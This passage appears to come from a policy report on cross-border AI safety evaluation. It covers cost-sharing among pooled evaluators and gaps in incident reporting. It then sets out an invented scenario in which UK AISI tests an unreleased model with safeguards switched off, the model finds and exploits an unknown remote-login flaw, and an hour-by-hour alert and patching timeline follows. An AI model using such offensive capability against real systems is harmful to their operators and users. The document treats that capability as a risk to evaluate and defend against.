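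Free riding is a harder problem for a pooled evaluator than for a pair of countries. If one of the ten members left, the others would each pay £7.3 million instead of £6.6 million, while the country that left could still read the public reports. Members could limit transcripts, early access to results and the right to choose test questions to those who pay. They should share urgent warnings with non-members too, because attackers can use a non-member's unpatched systems to reach members' systems.

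Many countries would have trouble acting on a warning even if they received one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed how prepared 24 countries were and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Exchanging risk information across borders and rehearsing responses were also among the clearest gaps. The review, which the Beijing AI safety institute helped lead, used only public information, so it will have missed secret channels such as those of the Five Eyes.

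### From a partner's test to a patching order

Suppose Britain and Canada added deadlines to their partnership. In this invented example, UK AISI is testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The model finds an unknown flaw in a program that employees use to log in from home, and breaks in on four of its first six attempts. The countdown to the deadlines starts once a second tester has read the transcripts and confirmed the result.

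| Hours | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confirms the result | UK AISI |
| 4 | Sends a provisional alert to Canada's cyber centre and tells the program's maker | UK AISI |
| 5 | Acknowledges the alert, or London telephones | Canadian duty officer |
| 24 | Lists the important systems that run the program | Canadian cyber centre |
| 30 | Orders operators to restrict remote logins | Canadian government |
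| 72 | Releases a fix, which Canada orders operators to install within 48 hours | The maker, then the Canadian government |
| 120 | Have installed the fix or disconnected the program from the internet | Operators |
| 168 | Sends the full assessment, after which Canada confirms, changes or withdraws its order | UK AISI, then the Canadian government |

The provisional alert fits on one page. It gives the model version, notes that the safeguards were off, reports four successes in six attempts, and lists what the testers don't yet know. The 95% interval for the success rate is very wide, from 22% to 96%, but restricting logins would be sensible at either end. The secret section describes the flaw, and the open section, which London has already cleared for operators, names the program and the precaution. The alert expires after 30 days unless Britain renews it.

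Of the 120 hours before the fix is in place, the British use four to prepare the alert, the maker uses 68 to write the fix, and the operators use 48 to install it. Neither government controls how long the maker takes, so Canada orders a precaution at hour 30 instead of waiting for the fix. But a slower British alert would delay everything that follows, and without an agreed deadline, nothing limits that delay.

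The acknowledgement at hour 5 is easy to leave out of an agreement. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach waited almost 36 hours for someone to deal with it. If the British alert waited as long because nobody telephoned, and the later Canadian steps took their usual time, the order to restrict logins would come at hour 65 instead of hour 30, leaving Canadian systems exposed for 35 more hours.

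Canada also has to decide beforehand who may issue the first order based on a provisional foreign finding, and which operators that order can legally bind. Otherwise, officials could easily spend the first day looking for someone authorized to sign it. The two governments could find such gaps by sending an unannounced practice alert twice a year, at least once on a weekend, and timing each step.
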